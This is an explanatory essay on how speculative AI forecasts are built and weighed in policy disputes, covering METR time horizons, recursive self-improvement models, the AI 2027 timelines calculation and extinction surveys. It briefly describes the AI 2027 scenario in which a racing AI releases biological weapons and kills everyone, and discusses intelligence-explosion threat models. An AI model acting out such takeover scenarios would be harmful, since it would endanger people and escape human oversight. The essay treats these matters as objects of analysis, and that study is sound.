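# Speculative long-range models in AI policy: how they are used and how much weight they deserve

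## What these models are, and what it means to give one weight

A speculative long-range model is a quantitative model, a structured forecast or a detailed scenario about artificial intelligence (AI) years ahead, whose main assumptions nobody can yet test against outcomes. People build such models because some of the most disputed questions in AI policy concern events without precedent: the arrival of AI that automates AI research, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems improve their successors ever faster, or human extinction. An insurer pricing car accidents can count last year's accidents. A government deciding whether to license the training of very large AI systems has no such count, so it reasons either from an explicit model or from assumptions that nobody has written down. (AI developers also call products such as GPT-4 "models". The plainer word for those is "systems".)

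### Four kinds of model

A trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements and extends it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, written at METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. They measured software tasks by the time a skilled person needs to complete them, and found that the length of task leading systems could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The curve doesn't explain why. In early 2025, leading systems could complete tasks of around 110 minutes. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take six and a half more doublings, or a little under four years at that pace. Kwa and colleagues allowed more time, projecting month-long tasks within five years if their results carry over to real software work.

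A causal or growth model is a set of equations for what drives progress, and the forecaster works out their consequences. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI progress could speed itself up with no extra staff or computing power. In the paper's baseline version, better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways: they change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI systems more capable, which helps with the research. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1% in total. For example, if the first effect adds 0.3% and the second adds 0.5%, the total is 0.8% and progress slows.

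Cunningham and colleagues then use rough data to test the condition. The loop is self-sustaining if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into a single score, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their back-of-the-envelope estimate is about 9%, which is too low, though they think the figure has been rising and call the uncertainty in both the data and the model vast. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) presents a broader model of the same family, in which investment increases computing power, more computing power allows more tasks to be automated, and the resulting growth funds more investment.

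Elicited probabilities are the estimates people give when researchers or forecasting platforms ask how likely something is or when it will happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", roughly AI that matches people across human work, by 2047. In the survey a year earlier, the median was 2060. When the 2023 survey asked about "full automation of labor" instead, the median was 2116. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people, but definitions vary, and a forecast for AGI means little without one.

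The format of a question can matter even more than its wording. The blogger titotal describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. College graduates who answered in percentages gave a median 2% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers first mentioned some very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, then asked for odds of "1 in X", and the median fell to 1 in 30 million.

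A narrative scenario is a story, with dates, of how events might unfold. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows one path from the AI systems of 2025 to automated AI research and beyond.

Published forecasts often combine these kinds of model. For example, a forecaster might put a trend from METR into an equation, use judgement to set the parameters that no data settle, and write up the result as a scenario. Readers can't tell from the predicted date alone which inputs were measured and which were guessed.

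### Time horizon, reference class, calibration, structural uncertainty

METR's time horizon has become the most common input to AI forecasts, and people misread it in predictable ways. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. To estimate it, METR times professionals on a set of software tasks, runs the AI system on the same tasks several times, and fits a curve for how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4.

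A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the system works alone. The system usually finishes much faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. Unlike most jobs, the tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring.

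The estimates are also imprecise. A note published by METR (2026) and written by one of the original paper's main authors gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimated horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. METR now calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short to measure them.

Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found a subtler problem. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

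A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster estimates the frequency of a new event. Much of an argument can hide in that choice. Someone who expects AI to spread like electricity can point to American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Someone who expects it to spread like online software can point to ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues mention both precedents. (Users are not productivity, so the ChatGPT case supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to.)

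Even a large reference class can give an unreliable estimate for an event far outside its range. titotal takes a catalogue of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths follows a statistical curve, and extends the curve to the death of everyone on Earth. This gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the data cover three orders of magnitude, the extension covers seven more, and a slight bend in the curve would make the answer a thousand times smaller. A count of deaths from AI so far would have a further problem, because it would describe present systems rather than the future ones that people worry about.

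A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so about 70 of every 100 events they give a 70% chance should happen. Checking calibration requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known. The forecasting platform Metaculus has a good record on resolved questions. But as Sarma and colleagues point out, skill on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy on unprecedented ones, and no expert has a track record on AGI.

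Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether a model has the right form, as distinct from doubt about the values fed into it. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) warns that good outcomes inside a model do not ensure good outcomes in the world. In AI forecasting, for example, if each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before, growth soon outpaces a steady exponential. The forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has a parameter for the strength of this acceleration. METR warns in its note that there is little data on this parameter, and that changing it alone can move the arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. Although the parameter is formally an input value, doubt about it is in substance doubt about the shape of progress.

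The usual remedy is sensitivity analysis, which means changing a model's assumptions, one by one or together, to see how much the output changes. It tests only the assumptions that someone thinks to change. In climate policy modelling, according to *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025), such analysis deals mainly with input values and much less with model structure. Error bands likewise reflect only the uncertainties that someone includes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to project dates for tasks of a workday, a workweek, a workmonth and a workyear, with bands from resampling the AI systems 10,000 times. It notes that the bands leave out the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks, and that the dates hold only if the trend continues.

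### Evidential weight and decision weight

People who ask whether a model deserves to be taken seriously may be asking about its evidential weight or its decision weight. Evidential weight is how far the model's output should move a reasonable person's belief. Decision weight is how far the output should change what a government does, which also depends on costs, stakes and whether the action can be undone. A government may be justified in taking a cheap precaution against a terrible event even if the forecast is shaky, and it may have no reason to act on an excellent forecast if no available action would help.

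Sarma and colleagues observe that two decisionmakers who accept identical forecasts can reasonably act differently because they have different objectives, options and tolerance for risk. They add that defence planners do not wait for agreement on the probability of a war before preparing for one. This matters most under deep uncertainty, where the parties cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, argues that officials often have only imprecise and contested expert probabilities to work with, and that doing nothing is one of the options. That seems right, but it shows only that a government cannot avoid choosing, not that any particular model should guide the choice.

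A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. The economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) illustrated this in *A Treatise on Probability* with two urns, one containing black and white balls in known, equal numbers and the other containing them in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but the first figure is based on much more knowledge. Keynes called this the "weight" of an argument. In his metaphor, probability measures the difference between the favourable and the unfavourable evidence, and weight measures their sum. He noted in the chapter *The Weight of Arguments* that new evidence may lower a probability but always adds weight.

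Keynes used "weight" to mean the amount of evidence behind a claim, whereas evidential weight, in the sense just given, is how far one model should shift belief. The two are connected because a model with little evidence behind it should usually shift belief less.

Keynes doubted that his idea had much practical significance, and for a single bet on a single ball he had a point, because both urns offer the same odds. The difference between the urns matters when the decision can wait or be changed later, because we can learn a lot from ten draws from the unknown urn but nothing new from ten draws from the known one. Most AI forecasts resemble the unknown urn, which is a reason to spend money on finding out more. Keynes agreed that when we know little but could learn more, the best action will often be to learn more, though he found no principle for when to stop. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities,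 methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, suggest publishing a measure of confidence next to each probability.

### Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong

How far, then, should a model's output move belief? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that a risk calculation gives the probability of an event only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has another term:

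P(event) = P(event if the model is sound) × P(sound) + P(event if not) × P(not sound)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

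Correcting an alarming AI forecast for doubts about the model usually lowers the probability. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of some severe harm, other evidence suggests 5%, and a reader puts 20% trust in the model. The combined probability is 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80, or 14%. At 60% trust it is 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40, or 32%. Each extra ten percentage points of trust adds 4.5 points to the result. The 5% must come from somewhere other than the model, or the reader counts the model twice. It should not be zero merely because the model is bad, since a bad argument for an event is not evidence that the event won't happen.

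The same arithmetic applies to reassuring models. If an opponent of regulation offers a model that puts the chance of harm at 0.1%, a reader who gives the model 60% weight and would otherwise estimate 5% should end up at about 2%, roughly twenty times the model's figure.

The answer now depends on the trust figure, which the model cannot supply. Ord and colleagues note in a footnote that no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is itself flawed, because that would require a further argument. The best a reader can do is break the judgement into parts. Ord and colleagues suggest asking separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. For an AI growth model, a reader might assign 70% to the economic theory, 50% to the choice of feedback loops and bottlenecks, and 95% to the code, which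 gives a product of 33%. These figures are still judgements, but a critic can now say which one is wrong, and outside tests of the model can inform each of them.

A separate argument for the same conclusion also helps, because the conclusion loses its support only if both arguments are flawed. But Ord and colleagues require the arguments to be independent, and forecasts that all start from METR's chart aren't independent.

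Whether the trust figure is worth arguing over depends on the decision. A measure's break-even probability is the chance of harm above which the measure is worth its cost. If a measure costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a $100 billion harm, its break-even probability is 1%, so the reader at 14% and the reader at 32% should both support it. If the same measure costs $20 billion, its break-even probability is 20%, so only the reader at 32% should support it. Reaching 20% requires a trust figure of one third.

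## How the models have been used in policy disputes

Readers can do this arithmetic only if they know what the model's probability depends on. That information tends to get lost when people use a model to support a policy demand. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, calls this problem a "radical foreshortening of the conditional", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann. For example, the argument that progress might accelerate enormously if AI automates AI research becomes, after a few retellings, a claim that the acceleration is coming. The paper is concerned with warnings of catastrophe, but arguments against regulation lose their conditions too, and some never included a number.

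### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI systems that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan and to test whether their systems could cause a catastrophe. Bareis and colleagues, who consider the bill's framing alarmist, quote its aim as preventing catastrophic harm from "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Among other objections, he wrote that California should not settle for a solution that was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

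The bill depended less on forecasting than this exchange suggests. None of its duties depended on AGI being near, and a developer that kept finding no danger in its tests would mainly have had to keep testing. The bill did rely on one prediction, that danger grows with the cost of training. Newsom disputed this, arguing that smaller, specialised systems might be just as dangerous. People can at least investigate that question with existing systems.

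"Empirical trajectory analysis" is an odd request if the complaint is speculation, because extending a trajectory into the future is also speculative. METR's chart of time horizons, published the following spring, fits the description about as well as anything does. But Newsom had not said what measurement, or what level of it, would have justified the bill, so the chart could not settle the dispute.

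In a reply to such demands at the time, Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, conceded that nobody had yet seen AI help an amateur build a bioweapon, but pointed out that a good policy would ensure nobody ever did. It argued that people who want evidence first should therefore state in advance which evidence would be enough. It also warned that waiting for a danger sign and then spending another 24 months on legislation might be too slow. At the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found, the length of task that AI systems can complete would grow about elevenfold over those 24 months.

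### AI 2027 among politicians

The date in the scenario *AI 2027* became its best-known feature. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a co-author of the scenario, says it made its team famous worldwide. The evidence that it influenced politicians is weaker. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the paper by one of Douthat's recent guests, evidently Daniel Kokotajlo. Vance didn't name the scenario, which is presumably why the Guardian wrote only that he "appeared" to refer to it, as relayed in Romanian by Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*.

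Vance was talking about the arms race with China. In the scenario, racing leads to the worse of the two endings, in which AI kills everyone. A politician who already worries about China can easily take the opposite lesson, that the United States has to win the race. Vance's remarks don't show that the scenario changed what he did.

The dates also changed as people repeated them. According to Antena 3, Kokotajlo's team presented 2027 as the most likely year for fully autonomous coding, and some members expected it later. The most likely year can still be improbable, and it can fall well before the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, but a title is too short to explain this.

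Antena 3 accidentally changed the date of extinction. In its account, the AI releases its biological weapons by the middle of the 2030s, but in the relevant passage, quoted in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, the release happens "in mid-2030".

Kokotajlo and his co-authors later moved their forecasts for autonomous coding to the early 2030s and for superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, to 2034. A Romanian article covered the change under a headline that means "The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon", but the same article reported that the new forecast no longer gave a date for the destruction of humanity.

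The scenario's critics simplified it too. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called it a work of fiction. It is written as a story, but it also includes a quantitative forecast, and a critic of that forecast has to say which assumption is wrong.

### The intelligence-explosion paper of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). The paper argues that governments urgently need to prepare for AI that compresses years of progress into months, and its claims can be traced from its data to its policy demands. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. All of them wrote in a personal capacity.

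Their evidence starts with company figures. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development (R&D) work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Outsiders have little to compare this with, because data on the automation of AI research depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The wording is also easy to misread. "High-level" here means broad guidance, but in Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026), a Hungarian report on the paper, the phrase reads more like a high degree of supervision, which is nearly the opposite.

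*The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. A rough calculation shows how much such a date depends on the assumed pace. A three-month project takes a person about 500 working hours, which is five doublings beyond the 16 hours at which METR's estimates stop being reliable. Nobody yet has good measurements in this range. Five doublings would take almost three years at seven months each, or about a year and a half at twice that pace.

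The most dramatic figure in the paper concerns what would happen next. In Qubit's version, some modelling suggests that progress could become ten times faster within a year and a half of full automation, so that a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) presents the same figure as the authors' own estimate and leaves out the starting point. A reader in Brazil would naturally count from the day of publication and arrive at March 2028. In Qubit's version the clock has not started, and it may not start for years. (Exame did keep another condition, that nothing blocks the process, and told readers that the explosion had not begun.)

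Other journalists kept the conditions but put them far from the claim. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, first wrote that, according to the authors, self-improving AI "will create" an intelligence explosion. Further down, he reported that they consider one far from certain, because it could be prevented by a shortage of computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or slow training runs. In South Korea, 최 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망”*, correctly described extinction as the extreme case, but the second half of his headline means "an intelligence explosion would mean human extinction".

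Some of Chan and colleagues' proposals depend on the model much more than others. They want companies to report how much of their research AI does and to have internal auditors. Both would be useful even if an intelligence explosion is unlikely, since they would produce data that forecasters lack. They also suggest a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities, which has much greater downsides if the forecast is wrong. Field (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found a similar difference in interviews with 25 researchers. Almost all favoured transparency-based measures, but they were split on whether regulators should set red lines.

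In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a think tank in Washington, separately assessed the letter's claims that full automation is close, that it would be dangerous, and that an option to slow it down is a good response. It found empirical support for rapid progress towards automation, but much less understanding of how far this would speed up AI or what risks would follow. It still recommended some preparation. A newspaper that reports only "experts warn of intelligence explosion" makes the claim that automation would be dangerous seem as well supported as the claim that it is close.

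Two months after the September paper, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up work inside Anthropic. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's central estimate had capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR said most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing the research. thezvi added that a "naive extrapolation" put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, less than a year away.

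The podcaster Rob Wiblin then told his audience that a growing body of evidence, including METR's report, suggested full automation of AI research was possible "as soon as 2027", and that California therefore had to act immediately. He didn't mention the interval, whose lower end of 1.3 times would mean some acceleration but hardly an emergency. He also didn't mention that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. That analysis bears directly on whether a twofold speed-up would keep growing, so readers of the public report must take the most important step partly on trust.

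### The extinction figures

After the Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause in advanced AI development, a moratorium on new data centres and a ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that he cited Hinton, "who has estimated that AI poses a 10-20% chance of wiping out humanity", though the figure does not appear in the words it quotes from Sanders. He asked, if leading scientists are concerned, "shouldn't we do everything in our power to prevent it?"

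Hinton gave that range, which covered the following thirty years, on BBC radio in December 2024. It is a personal judgement rather than the output of a published model, so critics cannot change an input to see how the result moves and can only question Hinton himself. In October 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's past predictions. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reported Hinton's answer and his support for a call by 400 scientists for a global body to contain AI.

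The number alone is also not enough to justify the demand. A 10% chance of extinction would justify very expensive measures if they worked. Whether it justifies a moratorium on data centres depends on how much the moratorium would lower that chance, which can't be worked out from Hinton's estimate.

Another widely used figure comes from a survey of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said on TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that the researchers' median view was that there is roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". This closely matches one result from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, whose timelines Sarma and colleagues cite, but the question behind that result differs from Scher's summary in several ways.

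The survey question covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes outcomes where people survive without any control over their future. The 10% was the median answer to a version about humans being unable to control advanced AI. The median was 5% for a version about AI advances in general, even though that version includes everything in the narrower one and should get an answer at least as high. Different respondents saw different versions, so individuals were not necessarily inconsistent, but the gap suggests that the wording affected the answers, as it did in the experiment titotal describes.

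The question also did not include the condition "if we keep building it". Respondents presumably allowed for the precautions they expected people to take, so their estimates might have been higher if they had been asked to assume no change of course. Scher's wording makes the number sound like an estimate of what a pause would prevent, which the survey did not measure.

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part, or 2,778 people. It is hard to know whether the other 85% were less worried or just busy. The answers also varied widely. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome, so a median of 5% or 10% doesn't represent a consensus.

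The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* reports that 53% of respondents to the same survey thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50% likely. The 53% is a share of respondents, though it is easy to misremember as a 53% chance of an explosion, which would be a stronger finding. The survey defined an intelligence explosion as technological progress becoming more than ten times faster in under five years because AI automates most R&D, which doesn't require superintelligence or loss of control.

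Politicians can also use the warning without a number. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about "the risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. The Center's statement contains no probability, date or model. That makes it harder to misquote than a forecast, but it doesn't help anyone choose between policies.

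### Models used against restriction

The most common argument against slowing down is that China would not. The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* quotes Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who accepted the need for guardrails but said "we have got to make sure that we don't lose our edge". The strong form of this argument depends on a long-range model that its users rarely write down. A pause would be a strategic disaster only if a decisive form of AI were near enough for the pause to matter, if China would keep going, and if the winner could both control the technology and keep it. None of these conditions is certain. Wiblin, for instance, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing the trained systems of American companies, in which case speeding up the American programme would also speed up China's.

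Chan and colleagues share the first of these premises. They argue that an intelligence explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones, and conclude that governments need ways to restrain it. So a supporter of racing cannot dismiss their forecast as science fiction and then rely on the same forecast to explain why losing would be intolerable. A weaker argument for racing avoids this contradiction by treating AI like ordinary technologies, where a country that falls behind loses money and influence. But those losses have to be weighed against other harms, and they wouldn't outweigh every safety rule.

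In a long paper on US strategy, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, RAND accepts the strategic premise but holds that nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go. It therefore recommends spending money now to keep options open, including on technology to verify possible international agreements.

Forecasts of lost growth have the same weaknesses as forecasts of catastrophe. They depend on assumptions about how much AI will add to output and how long a rule will delay it. Suppose AI would add one percentage point to annual growth in a $30 trillion economy, and a rule delays this by a year. Output is then about $300 billion lower in each year that follows, or $3 trillion over a decade (ignoring other growth and discounting). If the delay is only one month, the ten-year loss is $250 billion. If AI also adds only a tenth of a point to growth, the loss is $25 billion. Each of these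 figures could be presented with equal confidence, though the largest is 120 times the smallest. All three leave out any disaster the rule might prevent, so they estimate its cost but don't show whether it is worth having.

The Washington Post's editorial board made a similar argument without numbers. According to The Week, it wrote that people who build AI have no "special knowledge of what machines that do not yet exist will someday become", and warned that their alarm could lead Congress to overregulate a promising technology. The first point is fair, but it applies just as much to the second, because calling the technology promising is also a forecast about machines that don't exist yet.

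In August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 met a lukewarm reception, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the "doomer" predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong. His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan wrote that imminent AGI was now effectively disproved. Slower progress than expected is evidence against such predictions, and several forecasters moved their dates later over the following months, but forecasts for 2027 or 2030 could not yet be proved wrong in 2025.

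A year without AGI may be only weak evidence against a forecast that it will come soon. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that AGI arrives in 2025, 15% for 2026, 20% for 2027 and 60% for later or never. The chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is 40%. If 2025 passes without it, the forecaster drops the 5% and rescales the rest, and that chance falls to 35/95, or about 37%. A disappointing product might reasonably lower the figure further, but the advisers would have had to show by how much. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, forecasters were moving their dates earlier again by November 2026. Anyone who had based policy on the 2025 disappointment would have needed to change it within fifteen months.

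### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about technology can affect what it predicts, because the people who read it decide what to build. This is called reflexivity, and the usual example is Moore's Law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and projected that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the period to two years. Chip makers came to treat the projection as a schedule. From the 1990s they drew up shared roadmaps with their suppliers, setting out what each part of the industry had to achieve and by when. This planning helped keep the growth steady, because a supplier could invest in the next generation of equipment expecting its customers to be ready for it.

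Something similar may be happening in AI. Investors who expect powerful AI soon pay for more computing power, which helps developers build better systems, and these make the expectation look right. An extrapolation of METR's trend therefore assumes, among other things, that investors will keep believing in it. If they lose confidence, progress could slow for reasons unrelated to the limits of the technology.

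Forecasts and plans are also hard to tell apart when the same people make both. Qubit reports that OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. The September paper, which OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote, extrapolates to mid-2028. The two dates are therefore not independent evidence, though the extrapolation may still be right, since he is in a good position to know.

Racing can work the same way between countries. If American officials expect China to race, they speed up, and Chinese officials who see this have a reason to do the same. Chan and colleagues warn that "even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict". Believing that such a lead is possible could be enough, even if it isn't. A model that predicts a race may therefore help cause one, and the race would then seem to confirm the model.

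A warning can also delay or prevent what it predicts. thezvi notes that timelines get longer if companies or governments limit the pace of AI development. This makes it harder to learn from the outcome. If Congress passes a pause and no intelligence explosion has happened by 2030, supporters will credit the pause and opponents will conclude that there was never any danger. For evidence to help settle that dispute, a forecaster would have to publish forecasts with and without the pause before the vote, and name some nearer event on which the two forecasts differ.

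## Inside one influential model: the AI 2027 timelines forecast

*AI 2027* was published with the calculation behind its date, so anyone can check how much of that date rests on data. Its best-known predecessor, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, had less data to work with. Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then worked out when cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets would make that affordable. Her median estimate was around 2050.

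No AI system in 2020 was a good guide to how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra based her estimates on biology. Her lowest anchor was the computation a person's brain has done by age thirty, which is about 10²⁴ operations if the brain performs about 10¹⁵ per second for roughly 10⁹ seconds. Her highest was the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to anchors in between, which start from a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain and add an estimate of the training it needs.

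These inputs dominated the result because they were so uncertain. If chips and algorithms together halve the cost of a given training run every 18 months, a tenfold error in the required computation moves the date by about five years. Joseph Carlsmith's companion estimate of the brain's computation ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, which alone shifts the date by twenty years. The gap between the lowest and highest anchors shifts it by 85. The forecast therefore depended mostly on how Cotra divided her confidence among the anchors, and no experiment at the time could determine the right division.

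### Extending the time horizon

By 2025, METR's measurements allowed forecasters to start from AI systems instead of brains. The AI Futures Project wrote in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start". In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used METR's trend line to predict when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". They defined this as an AI system that would let the company, using 5% of its computing budget, run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The agents would not have to choose good research questions.

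Lifland and Jurkovic's first method extrapolates the time horizon until it is long enough for such a coder. It starts at 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no allowance for measurement error. METR's long-run trend had a doubling time of seven months, but this shortened to 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, and a separate set of coding tasks gave 2.5 months. Because the longest trend is the most robust and the shortest are the most recent, they used their judgement to choose a current doubling time in between, 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months.

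They disagreed widely about the finishing line. Jurkovic thought a horizon of 1.5 months would be enough. Lifland put the figure at six months for real work, then raised it to ten years to allow for the difference between real work and METR's tasks. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. (These are working times, so a year is 2,000 hours.)

The last big choice was the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take as long as the one before, a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%, respectively.

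The model then draws a value for each uncertain parameter, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times. It adds about four months for making the coder cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one month because companies' internal systems are better than the ones they sell.

AI progress also speeds up over the course of the forecast, because better AI helps with AI research. Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast as they would without AI, and Jurkovic assumed 5.5 times. They attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, which better AI does not speed up in this calculation. With Lifland's figure, overall progress would be (8.5 + 1) / 2 = 4.75 times as fast.

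Both forecasters got a median of 2027 from this method. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2025 to 2039 and Jurkovic's from 2025 to 2033.

### The arithmetic of the accelerating curve

If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less time, the first n doublings take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10T, so all the doublings together take ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so it has no effect on that date.

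Going from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's threshold takes about ten doublings, and reaching Lifland's takes a little over sixteen. The table gives the months needed from March 2025 at the central doubling time, before the adjustments for cost, secrecy or AI's help with research.

| Shape of the curve | To 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | To 10 years (Lifland) | To an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 | 37 | 45 |
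| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 | 73 | never |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 71 | 168 | never |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, so it would be reached 28 months later on the steady curve but less than eight months later on the accelerating curve. This helps explain how two people with such different views of what a superhuman coder requires could arrive at the same median year.

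The 10% reduction matters at least as much as the first doubling time, because the total time until the horizon becomes infinite is the first doubling time divided by the percentage. That total is 90 months at 5% and 30 months at 15%. In the April 2025 version, Lifland and Jurkovic used exactly 10% in every accelerating run.

Near the end of the curve, the horizon rises from 1,000 work-years to 10,000 in about five weeks. This rise is hard to connect with anything that companies do, because five weeks is too short for new chips or data to make much difference, and the calculation already counts AI's help with research separately.

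### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland placed more weight on a second method, which begins with five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks. The median person scored 0.66 after eight hours, and the best AI system scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic defined success as 1.5, roughly what the best human could achieve. They fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling, to AI scores over time, and it reached 1.5 during 2026.

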